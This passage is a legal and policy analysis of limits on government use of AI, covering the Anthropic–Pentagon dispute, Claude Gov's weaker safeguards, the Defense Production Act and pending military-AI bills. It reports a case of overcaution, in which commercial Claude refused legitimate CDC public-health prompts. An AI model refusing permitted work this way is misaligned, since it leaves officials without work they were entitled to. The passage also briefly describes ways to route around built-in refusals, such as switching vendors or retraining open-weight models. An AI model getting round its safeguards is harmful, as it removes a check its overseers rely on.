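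Section 4713 gives the same power to the head of each agency, so an immigration service could use it against a vendor that refused to let its model search Americans' location records. The service would have to show a national security reason, which would be harder for it than for the Pentagon in wartime.

OpenAI's position is uncertain too. The Pentagon accepted a clause in OpenAI's contract that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, but the majority's definition does not depend on whether the government once agreed to a limit. If OpenAI enforced the clause against the Pentagon's wishes, for instance by shipping a version of its model that refused such work, a future Secretary could call that manipulation. A vendor whose limits exist only in its contract would have a better defence, since it could say that it had never controlled how its product ran. The majority's reasoning therefore most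 threatens limits that a company trains into its model, even though those limits do not need a judge to enforce them.

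## 2025 to 2026: limits built into the AI model

A trained refusal takes effect without a lawsuit or a judge deciding whose account to believe. It is not necessarily the strongest limit on a government, though, because a government that dislikes a vendor's built-in limits has several ways to remove or avoid them. Anthropic's two disputed limits did not work through trained refusals.

### What Claude Gov contained

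The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them. The first is training. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and also to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The second is separate software that checks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The third is the usage policy, which customers agree to follow. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a weaker form of each:

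| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Refuses some tasks, and may refuse to work with classified material | Different guardrails, with training to handle classified material |
| Real-time safeguards | Can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Full list of restrictions | Shorter list, which kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

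The two bans were therefore in the one layer that doesn't affect how the software runs. Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, that it could influence a model's behaviour only before the Pentagon started using it. If an officer had used Claude Gov to search the records of a million Americans, the system might have logged a high risk score that only the government could read.

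### The refusals at the disease control agency

The best-documented case of a built-in limit obstructing the government occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, but a model trained not to help make biological weapons could easily mistake its questions for harmful ones, which may be what happened.

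Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its work. During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the problem was "now almost resolved". Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly. Their concern was reasonable, because officials with a lawful purpose had to wait for a private company to fix its product, and an army might not have time. But the CDC had the wrong version of Claude for its work, which is a reason to test a model before relying on it.

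### Why refusals are imprecise

Someone might ask an AI model to list every phone that was near a certain mosque on a Friday evening. The same words could come from a detective with a warrant after a bombing, an agency compiling a file on the worshippers, or an engineer testing the database. The software around the model may include a note that the user has legal authority, but the customer writes that note and the model has no way to check it.

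Mass surveillance is especially hard for a model to detect because it depends on scale. An agency could divide 300 million people's records among thousands of copies of a model and give each copy one file at a time. Summarising one person's movements is an ordinary police task, so no single copy would have a clear reason to refuse.

A strike is easier to recognise, at least when the model controls the weapon. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Judge Katsas noted that Claude could be set up to identify a target, confirm that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike itself. But an officer's approval takes place outside the model. A model can ask for confirmation, but a hurried person or another program can answer yes. If the model only ranks targets for other software to attack, its input may not show whether an officer will review the list.

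Stricter training would catch more abuses but also block more legitimate work, as happened at the CDC. Anthropic's argument for its weapons ban, that Claude was not reliable enough, also applies to limits built into the model. A model that cannot reliably choose a target probably cannot reliably judge which orders are lawful either.

### When training counts as a risk

Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, trained behaviour may itself count as a supply-chain risk. Katsas listed training first among Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, including both the constitution and specific refusals. He quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

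An agency can test for and accept a definite restriction, such as a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, but a general tendency to respect privacy is much vaguer. If both can be grounds for excluding a vendor, the vendor cannot protect itself just by deleting a few rules, because all training gives a model some tendencies. Most tendencies, however, would never lead the Pentagon to exclude a vendor.

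The exclusion could also spread beyond the Pentagon. Anthropic pointed out that the 2018 act created a council of agencies that can recommend barring a supplier across the federal government, and that a Pentagon designation could start that process. As far as the company knew, the government had publicly used the act only once before, against a Swiss firm with ties to Russia.

A vendor can lower the risk by telling the agency in advance what its model will refuse. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares its answers with people's. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, a disclosed guardrail is not sabotage. Disclosure would make it harder for officials to argue that milder measures could not have managed the problem, though it would not take a vendor outside the D.C. Circuit's definition.

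### Could the government order an unrestricted model?

On February 24, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, against Anthropic. Accounts of the threat differed. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited people familiar with the meeting as saying the Pentagon would use the software even if the company did not agree. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) cited an Axios report that the Pentagon would make the company "tailor its model to the military's needs". The day after the threat, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the legality depended on what the government was demanding, and that the Act's ambiguities could favor either side. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

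The Act lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, and require a company to accept such orders if he finds it capable of performing them. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Hegseth could have demanded any of three things:

1. Claude on its existing terms, ahead of other customers. The Act plainly allows this.
2. The same Claude without the usage policy. Regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. The government could answer that the Pentagon had a specially negotiated policy, so its terms were not regular ones.
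3. A new Claude, retrained to drop its refusals. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic did not supply such a model. The government could point out that Anthropic had already made a special version for national security customers.

The second demand would have given the Pentagon nearly everything it wanted, because the two bans existed only in writing. The third demand is much harder to justify. The Act's power to make companies accept orders is meant to give defence work priority, which suggests that Congress was thinking about who gets a product first, not how it is designed. According to Business Today (2026), governments have used the Act mainly for hardware and industrial capacity, and not typically to make software companies remove safeguards. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat probably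 the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history.

The government's best precedent might be President Trump's 2020 order under the Act for General Motors to make ventilators, though the carmaker was already preparing to do so with a specialist manufacturer. The Act also gives priority to contracts that the President "deems" necessary or appropriate for national defence. After *Webster*, the case of the dismissed CIA technician, a judge would be unlikely to question that judgement. But whether the Act covers an order to redesign a product is a question of law, which judges now decide for themselves. They might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authority from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. Justice Kavanaugh has argued that this doctrine does not ordinarily apply to national security.

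### Is retraining a kind of speech?

Anthropic could also have argued that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing a company to express values it rejects. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when a judge ordered it to write software to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple said it had never made such software and that forcing its engineers to write it would be compelled speech. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled.

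The Supreme Court gave companies some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) when it said a social media platform can be engaged in expression when it decides which posts to show. Training a model to follow written principles is arguably similar. Amodei's description of Claude's character would help this argument, but it also helped the Pentagon show how much control Anthropic has over Claude.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) supports the other side. Some law schools did not want to help military recruiters because the military excluded openly gay people. The Court unanimously upheld a law that withdrew federal funds from universities that gave military recruiters less access than they gave other employers. It reasoned that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own. A court could reason the same way about a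 soldier who asks Claude for a list of targets. The argument against compelled retraining seems stronger than the one against compelled access, because retraining would require Anthropic's engineers to write something new.

The government never tested any of this. According to a contributor to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped the threat by February 27 in favour of the supply-chain designation.

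In June 2026, within four months of threatening Anthropic over limits it thought too strict, the administration acted against the company over limits it thought too weak. It forced Anthropic to take its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for a time after a report about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), a fiercely critical account, blames a partisan grudge over the outside expert Anthropic had asked to review the report. A White House official said "our hands were tied". Dozens of security specialists signed a letter arguing that other models could do the same things.

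### The "unbiased AI" order

The government can also influence a model's training through what it agrees to buy. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", telling agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

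In December 2025 OMB, the President's budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and they must ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and descriptions of the model. The order also requires contracts to make the vendor pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem. It allows exceptions for national security systems.

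There is a fair case for this requirement. A citizen who asks a government chatbot about a benefit should not get the developer's politics, and a vendor can comply by disclosing the judgements it has built in. But officials are the first to decide what counts as ideological. An immigration agency might say that a model that hesitates to search Americans' location records is ideologically biased towards privacy. A vendor that publishes its principles, as Anthropic does, could reply that it has hidden nothing.

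The order probably does not violate the First Amendment on its face, since a government may choose what it buys. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving AIDS grants adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled what they said outside the funded programme. So an agency can ask for a neutral model for its own staff, but it would have a much weaker legal case for demanding that the vendor change the model for everyone else.

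### Ways round a built-in limit

A government can avoid these arguments by buying from another vendor, as the Pentagon has done, or by connecting several models to the same system and sending any request that one refuses to the next. Some companies publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. An agency that runs one on its own computers has no vendor monitoring its use and no safeguards outside the model unless it adds them. Anyone with the files can also retrain the model to refuse less.

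These workarounds have drawbacks. Open-weight models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, and changing the model inside a weapons system means testing everything again. A built-in limit is also harder to remove than a policy or a contract. An installed model does not change, so an official cannot remove a refusal by signing a memorandum and has to replace that version of the model.

### Locks and logs

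Engineers can also build a system so that it carries out a legal rule and records whether anyone has broken it. The United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks since the 1960s, so that a crew cannot arm one without a code from higher command. The Pentagon could build a system for approving AI strikes in a similar way:

1. The software proposes a target and saves the evidence it relied on.
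2. An officer reviews the evidence and signs the order with a digital key that nobody else holds.
3. The weapon checks the signature and will not fire without it.
4. The system adds the order to a log. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.
5. Each day the unit sends the latest code to an inspector outside its chain of command. The code reveals nothing about the targets, but anyone who rewrites the log afterwards can no longer make it match.

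None of this requires a model to judge who is asking or whether an order is lawful. An officer could still approve strikes without reading the evidence, but the log would show how long each review took. If it showed forty approvals in ten minutes, an inspector would have a specific record to ask about. A ship under missile attack would need an exception, and the log should record when it is used.

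The FBI's experience suggests that such records can help with surveillance as well. Its agents may search messages collected under the 2008 law at issue in *Clapper*. A 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described some 278,000 searches that broke the rules. Government reviewers could trace them because the system recorded searches. By then the FBI had changed the software, so that agents had to deliberately choose to include that database and needed a lawyer's approval to run 100 or more searches at once. Searches for Americans fell from about three million to about 120,000 in a year. The improvement depended on a court that must regularly reapprove the programme and could therefore demand changes. Most AI systems are not subject to a court with that power.

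A vendor should be careful about adding such features on its own initiative. A lock the Pentagon had not asked for would "deny" a function under the D.C. Circuit's reading. Section 4713 also covers suppliers that may "extract data", so sending logs back to the vendor could create a new risk. It is safer for the agency to order the lock and keep the log, with an inspector general or a court holding the codes.

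### The two test rules inside a model

If a vendor trained its model to refuse unapproved strikes and mass surveillance, the refusals would work without a lawsuit for as long as the government kept using that model. If the government replaced it, people facing strikes or surveillance would have no right to that protection, because no law entitles them to have the Pentagon use a model that refuses.

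The vendor could sue if the government punished it for the refusals or ordered it to remove them. Anthropic's two cases show that the vendor would pass the first two gates, because it would have a clear injury and judges would be willing to decide whether a statute allowed the punishment. At the third gate, the D.C. Circuit would probably accept the Pentagon's prediction that a model trained to refuse might fail in combat. Even if the vendor won, the Pentagon would not have to choose a model with safeguards.

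A signed approval and a protected log would strengthen the strike rule more if another law already required approval and let victims sue. A judge could then check for a valid signature, which takes no military expertise. The presumption in *Latif* that official records are accurate would also be more reasonable if nobody could have rewritten them unnoticed. But the log would not create a right to sue. Under *Reynolds*, the government could still try to withhold the whole file from the plaintiff, although an inspector general could read it.

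A log of surveillance searches would show inspectors how many people were searched in total, which no single request reveals. It could also help someone prove standing if a court or an inspector disclosed that her name was in it, though most people in the log would never find out.

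## Limits written into statute: older models and the AI bills of 2024 to 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required an officer to approve each lethal AI strike, and none specifically barred agencies from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. But Congress has passed laws to restrain the executive on wiretaps, interrogation and war, some of which worked much better than others.

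### Wiretaps

In the 1970s a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that intelligence agencies had spied for decades on Americans, including Martin Luther King. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally had to show a special court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Officials who wiretapped without legal authority faced up to five years in prison, and their targets could sue. Congress also made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of such surveillance, so that a President could not claim another source of authority for it.

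By 2012 the court had refused only 11 of more than 33,000 applications. Critics call it a rubber stamp, while its defenders say government lawyers fix or withdraw weak applications before a judge can refuse them. But for over twenty years the executive did at least apply to the court.

After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept international calls and emails without court orders. When *The New York Times* exposed the programme in December 2005, the Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly allowed it by authorising force against al-Qaeda, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) would be unconstitutional if it barred the programme. Prosecutors charged nobody for the wiretaps. In 2008 Congress legalised much of what the agency had been doing, under looser court supervision, and gave immunity from lawsuits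 to the phone companies that had helped. It also required any further exception to FISA to be express, which ruled out the argument that Congress had allowed one implicitly.

One group came close to winning damages. The Treasury Department had accidentally sent an Islamic charity in Oregon a secret document suggesting that the government had eavesdropped on its lawyers. Judges would not let the charity use the document, but in 2010 a district judge found enough public evidence of the surveillance to award two of the lawyers about $20,000 each. An appeals court reversed the award in 2012. Congress had let victims sue a "person" who broke the law, but the court held that this did not clearly consent to suits against the United States itself.

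### Interrogation

After photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam, proposed two rules that became part of the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. One banned "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment of anyone in American custody, anywhere in the world. The other barred the Defense Department from using any interrogation technique not listed in the Army Field Manual.

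Bush signed the act but added that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. In 2007 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the CIA could keep prisoners awake for up to four days without breaking the first rule. They could not have approved that for the military, because the manual did not list it. The second rule did not cover the CIA, and Bush vetoed a bill that would have extended it to the agency. President Obama extended it by executive order in 2009, and Congress wrote the extension into law in 2015. Donald Trump said in January 2017 that he thought torture worked, but he did not change the rule.

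The manual rule had no special court and gave prisoners no right to sue. It worked mainly because an interrogator, or the sergeant watching him, could check a list to see whether the interrogator was breaking the rule. The Army could weaken the rule by rewriting the manual, so in 2015 Congress barred the Army from authorizing force or threats in the manual and required it to publish any change 30 days before the change took effect.

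### Wars, and the money for them

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto, requires a President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into "hostilities". The President must withdraw them within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. Congress did not define "hostilities". When American aircraft were still bombing Libya after 60 days in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, partly because the United States had no ground troops there and faced little risk of casualties.

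Judges have not helped enforce statutory limits on war. When House members sued during the 1999 air war over Kosovo, the D.C. Circuit held that they lacked standing, partly because Congress could have stopped the war itself. By July 2026, American forces had been fighting Iran for months without congressional authorisation. According to NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike*, Democratic senators filibustered the annual defence bill partly to protest against the war.

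Cutting off money has worked better. In 1973 Congress cut off money for combat in or over Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam, effective August 15, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. Since 2011 Congress has barred the Pentagon from spending money to bring Guantánamo's wartime prisoners to the United States. Obama wanted to close the prison and objected to the ban, but he obeyed it.

Spending bans can also leave gaps. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other entity "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support rebels in Nicaragua. National Security Council staff decided that the council was not such an entity and kept supporting the rebels, using foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors later charged several people with lying or obstruction, but the ban itself carried no criminal penalty.

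### What a drafter can learn

The main ways to write a law that leaves judges less room to defer are these:

1. Prohibit an act outright. Interrogators could check themselves against a list, whereas lawyers could argue for years about "degrading".
2. Define the terms, including who has to obey.
3. Allow no waiver, or require a prompt report of each one. A report alone may not be enough. In 2014 Obama traded five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody was punished.
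4. Name the people who may sue, and name the United States as a defendant.
5. Set the standard of review. In 1974 Congress told judges to decide afresh whether an agency had properly classified a document that someone requested under the Freedom of Information Act, and allowed them to read it in private. Judges still give "substantial weight" to the agency's explanation, as the lawmakers who negotiated the text had said they should. A drafter who wants less deference has to say so explicitly.
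6. Specify a remedy, such as deleting the data or paying a fixed minimum sum.

A law can work without some of these if officials have other reasons to obey it, as the interrogation rule shows. But a person under secret AI surveillance has no one like a sergeant to check that officials follow the law.

### What Congress has enacted on military AI

Congress has legislated on the Pentagon's AI mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The 2025 act declares a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. But "should" in a statement of policy does not forbid anything, and a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it.

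Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law and AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act. The ones most relevant to limits on use, with their predecessors, are these:

| Provision | What it requires | Does it limit how the military uses AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 act | A briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 | No, it requires a report |
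| 2025 act, nuclear weapons | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards | No, it states a policy |
| 2025 act, autonomous weapons | Annual reports until 2029 on approvals and deployments | No, it requires a report |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Written notice within 30 days of a waiver of Directive 3000.09 | No, it requires a report |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | A security framework for AI systems, which contractors must follow | Only through security standards |
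| 2026 act, section 1533 | A common way to assess the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 | Not directly, since the Pentagon sets the standards |
| 2026 act, section 1535 | A committee on advanced AI, with a report due by January 31, 2027 | No, it requires plans |
| 2026 act, foreign AI | A ban on certain products, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek | Yes, it bans the products |

Congress wrote a flat prohibition when the vendor was Chinese, but it mostly asked for paperwork on the Pentagon's own conduct. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to give its reason for a waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, all in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. This has some value, because committee members who read that a weapon skipped its safety review for an "urgent military need" can call the Secretary to explain. But they might never learn that a waiver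 has outlasted its estimate, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest amending the section to require an update.

Section 1533 leaves two gaps in the Pentagon's assessment of its major AI systems. The Pentagon does not have to finish the assessment until January 2028, although companies release new models many times a year. "Major" means a system with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool that forty specialists use might escape assessment.

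### Senator Slotkin's bill

The dispute with Anthropic prompted several bills that would go further. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced hers on March 17, 2026, eight days after Anthropic sued. It is only a few pages long. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI in three ways:

1. To launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.
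2. To monitor, track, profile or target anyone in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from.
3. To use lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The surveillance clause is the better of the two relevant clauses. It would ban an agency from searching everyone's location records, even records it had bought, because the agency has no individual reason to search most of them. The bill allows no waiver of this ban. It covers the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, but not the FBI, the CIA or the immigration agencies. A second sentence bans using AI "solely" to monitor constitutionally protected activities. The word "solely" weakens that ban, as it did Biden's 2024 framework, but the clause's first sentence would prohibit most of the monitoring that the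 second allows.

*Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, described the bill as a ban on autonomous weapons killing "without human authorization". The bill's text is weaker. It adds "supervision" to the phrase about judgement that the Pentagon has used since 2012, and a soldier watching a screen could supply both judgement and supervision without authorising any particular strike.

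The bill's one important change is to require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive as it stood on January 25, 2023. The Secretary could no longer weaken that standard by rewriting the directive, as Trump ordered in June. But the 2023 text includes a waiver, and the bill adds another.

The Secretary could waive the weapons rule for a year at a time, but would have to sign the waiver personally and notify Congress within five days. He would also have to certify that "extraordinary circumstances" required it and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to do something the commander did not intend. Reliable figures on human error in comparable conditions may not exist, and a machine that errs only as often as a person may still kill more people by mistake because it may fire far more often.

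Slotkin's bill does not include a right to sue, a standard of review or a remedy. An American whom the military had wrongly tracked could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if she found out, but someone wounded in a war zone could not. The bill would not protect vendors from retaliation, since it leaves sections 3252 and 4713 unchanged, but it would help them indirectly. The uses it prohibits would no longer be lawful, so a vendor's agreement to "any lawful use" would no longer cover them, and the Pentagon could not avoid the prohibition by switching vendors.

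### Other bills, and the defence bill in December

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a longer bill in June. According to her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the Secretary would have to designate uses such as lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations as "high-consequence". An Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would then approve each such system in writing, after realistic testing. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that the bill would also bar the department from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons. Congressional committees could question the official who signed, though the approval would cover the system and not each strike.

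Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defence, introduced the bill that has got furthest. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Coons's office argues that a rigorous framework for human oversight "is not a brake on adoption". Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of the Coons-Reed text into the draft 2027 defence bill, which the committee approved on June 10.

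The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law. Autonomous systems would also need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they select targets. The record-keeping requirement may matter most in court, because it would give a plaintiff or an inspector something specific to request. The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It still relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", and its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals.

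The House version mostly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year. Basumallik and colleagues note that the new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version of the defense bill, which got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its version eight days later by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House leaders attached a bill requiring stricter voter identification, which Trump had threatened to make Congress send him before he would sign anything else.

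By December, House and Senate leaders were settling the final text of the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that they had agreed to add AI chip export controls and could release the bill within days. Until then, the Senate's detailed rules and the House's looser instruction remain proposals. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so it will probably pass one again, but negotiators could easily drop a provision on autonomous weapons in the last round of bargaining.

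### One rule, written twice

The ban on mass surveillance shows how much the drafting matters. A weak version might read: "No agency shall use artificial intelligence for unauthorized mass surveillance of Americans, except as the agency's head deems necessary to national security." A senator could announce that as a ban. A strong version would take more space:

1. No federal agency may use AI to search or combine records of the movements, communications, web browsing or associations of people in the United States, however it got the records, unless a court order covers those people or the place and time being searched.
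2. If someone's life is in danger, the agency may search first, but must apply to the court within 24 hours and delete the results if the judge refuses.
3. The agency must log every search and, within a year, notify each person it singled out, unless a judge approves a delay.
4. Anyone whose records an agency searched in violation of this law may sue the United States, which consents to the suit.
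5. The judge decides afresh, without deferring to the agency, whether it broke the law. The judge may read classified evidence in private, and the state secrets privilege does not prevent this.
6. The judge may order the agency to stop, delete everyone's unlawfully searched records, and pay each plaintiff at least $1,000.

Few people could sue under the weak version, because almost nobody would know that an agency had searched their records. The strong version requires that they be told, which removes the guesswork that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. But they might still be unable to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list that included terrorists. Congress had given them a right to sue, but the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses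 had a concrete injury. Government lawyers would compare a search whose results no official had read to the reports that were never sent to businesses. Someone the system had flagged for an official's attention would have a better claim, because courts have long treated intrusion into private affairs as a harm. The strong version might therefore protect the few people an agency looks at closely better than the millions whose records it searches.

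Both versions raise legal questions that a court would ordinarily decide, but the weak version leaves a court little to decide. "Unauthorized" refers back to existing law, which lets agencies buy the records, and after *Webster* a judge would have little power to review what an agency head "deems" necessary. Under the strong version, the judge decides whether there was a search and whether an order covered it, and the agency's log should show both. The government would probably object that Congress cannot remove the privilege because it comes partly from the President's constitutional powers. The Supreme Court has not settled that question.

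The weak version leaves plaintiffs to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which provides no damages. The strong version expressly lets a judge order relief for people who have not sued, which addresses the problem *CASA* created.

The strong version would hinder some investigations. A detective with an order covering a bombing could still search for phones near it, but an analyst with a vague hunch about a foreign spy could not search everyone's records to test it. Officials would say that such hunches sometimes stop attacks. Congress would have to decide whether to accept the risk of missing one, a decision that a weak clause lets it avoid.

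### The commander in chief

Congress can mostly regulate domestic surveillance without serious constitutional objections, but a law requiring an officer to approve each lethal AI strike faces a much more serious one. In an 1866 case about military trials, Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A President could argue that this includes deciding whether to let a drone fire on its own when the enemy is jamming its radio. If the enemy fires first while the drone waits for approval, American soldiers could die because of the law.

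An older case, *Little v. Barreme* (1804), supports Congress. In 1799, during the undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the President to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but the navy's orders also covered ships sailing from them. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as it was leaving a French port, and it turned out to be Danish. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the President's orders could not make an unlawful seizure legal and that Little personally owed damages, which Congress later reimbursed. The case concerned trade at sea, not killing the enemy, so it does not settle the question, but it shows a court enforcing a statute that limited a military operation.

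Congress could reduce the conflict by exempting defence against incoming missiles and other sudden attacks, where nobody has time to approve anything. It could also regulate equipment by refusing to pay for any weapon that can fire without an officer's digital signature. The Constitution gives Congress control over spending and the duty to provide the armed forces, so this funding limit would be much easier to defend than a law on how commanders must fight. The President would also need new money to get round it.

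### Slow laws

Statutes are slow to pass and can become outdated. In 1978 Congress defined electronic surveillance partly by whether a call travelled by wire or by radio. International calls later moved from satellites to undersea cables, and by 2007 the government was complaining that it needed court orders to intercept foreigners abroad just because their messages passed through American wires. It had a good case, and Congress changed the law.

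A law that defined mass surveillance by the kind of AI model in use could go out of date even faster. But the strong clause above depends on whose records an agency searches, and the interrogation rule depends on what an interrogator does to a prisoner, so neither has much to do with technology. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress prescribes detailed rules for autonomous weapons, it could have them expire after a year or two. That would force lawmakers to revisit them, but a hostile President could escape the rules by vetoing the renewal.

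### Two black boxes

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes an old problem of secrecy worse. The public cannot see inside national security agencies, and officials there often cannot see how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Even a judge who read a classified file might find only a score that nobody could fully explain.

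This is a serious problem for any statute whose test is the quality of a machine's reasoning. It is less serious for one that requires an officer's signature or a court order, because ordinary records can show whether those exist. Deeks has also suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, which Congress tightened in 1991 after the scandal over Nicaragua. Under that law, the President must approve each operation in a written finding and generally notify the intelligence committees, and a finding cannot authorise anything that breaks a statute. A similar rule for the riskiest military uses of AI would work without a plaintiff. Its main weakness is that the committees can rarely tell the public what they have learned.

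Congress can also enforce a law by withholding money. The 2026 defence act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats. This was a far lighter burden on him than a court order might have been, but it concerned actual strikes, which courts almost never examine.

Inspectors general can also be effective when Congress tells them what to look for. In 2006 it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's demands for phone and financial records. The audit found that agents had sent phone companies more than 700 letters claiming an emergency, often when there was none. The FBI stopped using the letters and tightened its rules. No lawsuit had uncovered the practice, and the people whose records the FBI took had no way of knowing.

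But the President can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that a statute requires. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. If Congress wants inspectors to check AI logs, it could protect them better by allowing removal only for misconduct, but the Supreme Court has been hostile to such limits on the President's control of officials.

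### Why state laws do not fill the gap

State legislatures pass laws much faster than Congress, and many have legislated on AI. But they cannot control federal agencies, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme and courts have long held that a state may not regulate the federal government without its consent. In 1920 the Supreme Court overturned Maryland's conviction of a post office driver for driving without a state licence. On the same principle, California could not require an army unit to have an officer approve a strike, or fine an immigration agency for running everyone's location records through an AI model.

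Congress can consent to state regulation of federal agencies. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that federal sites in Kentucky did not need the state's air pollution permits, and the next year Congress changed the law to require them. Congress could likewise let states apply their surveillance laws to federal agencies, but it seems more likely to limit state authority. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 defence bill might include a similar measure, after negotiators dropped one from the previous year's bill.

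States can still limit the data that federal agencies get from state police and private companies. They can forbid their own police to share camera footage or licence plate records, since the federal government generally cannot order state officers to carry out its programmes. They can also restrict what companies sell. Maryland, for example, bars many companies from selling people's precise location data, which stops those companies from selling it to federal agencies. A court would probably strike down a law that banned only sales to the federal government, as discrimination against that government, so a ban on all sales is safer.
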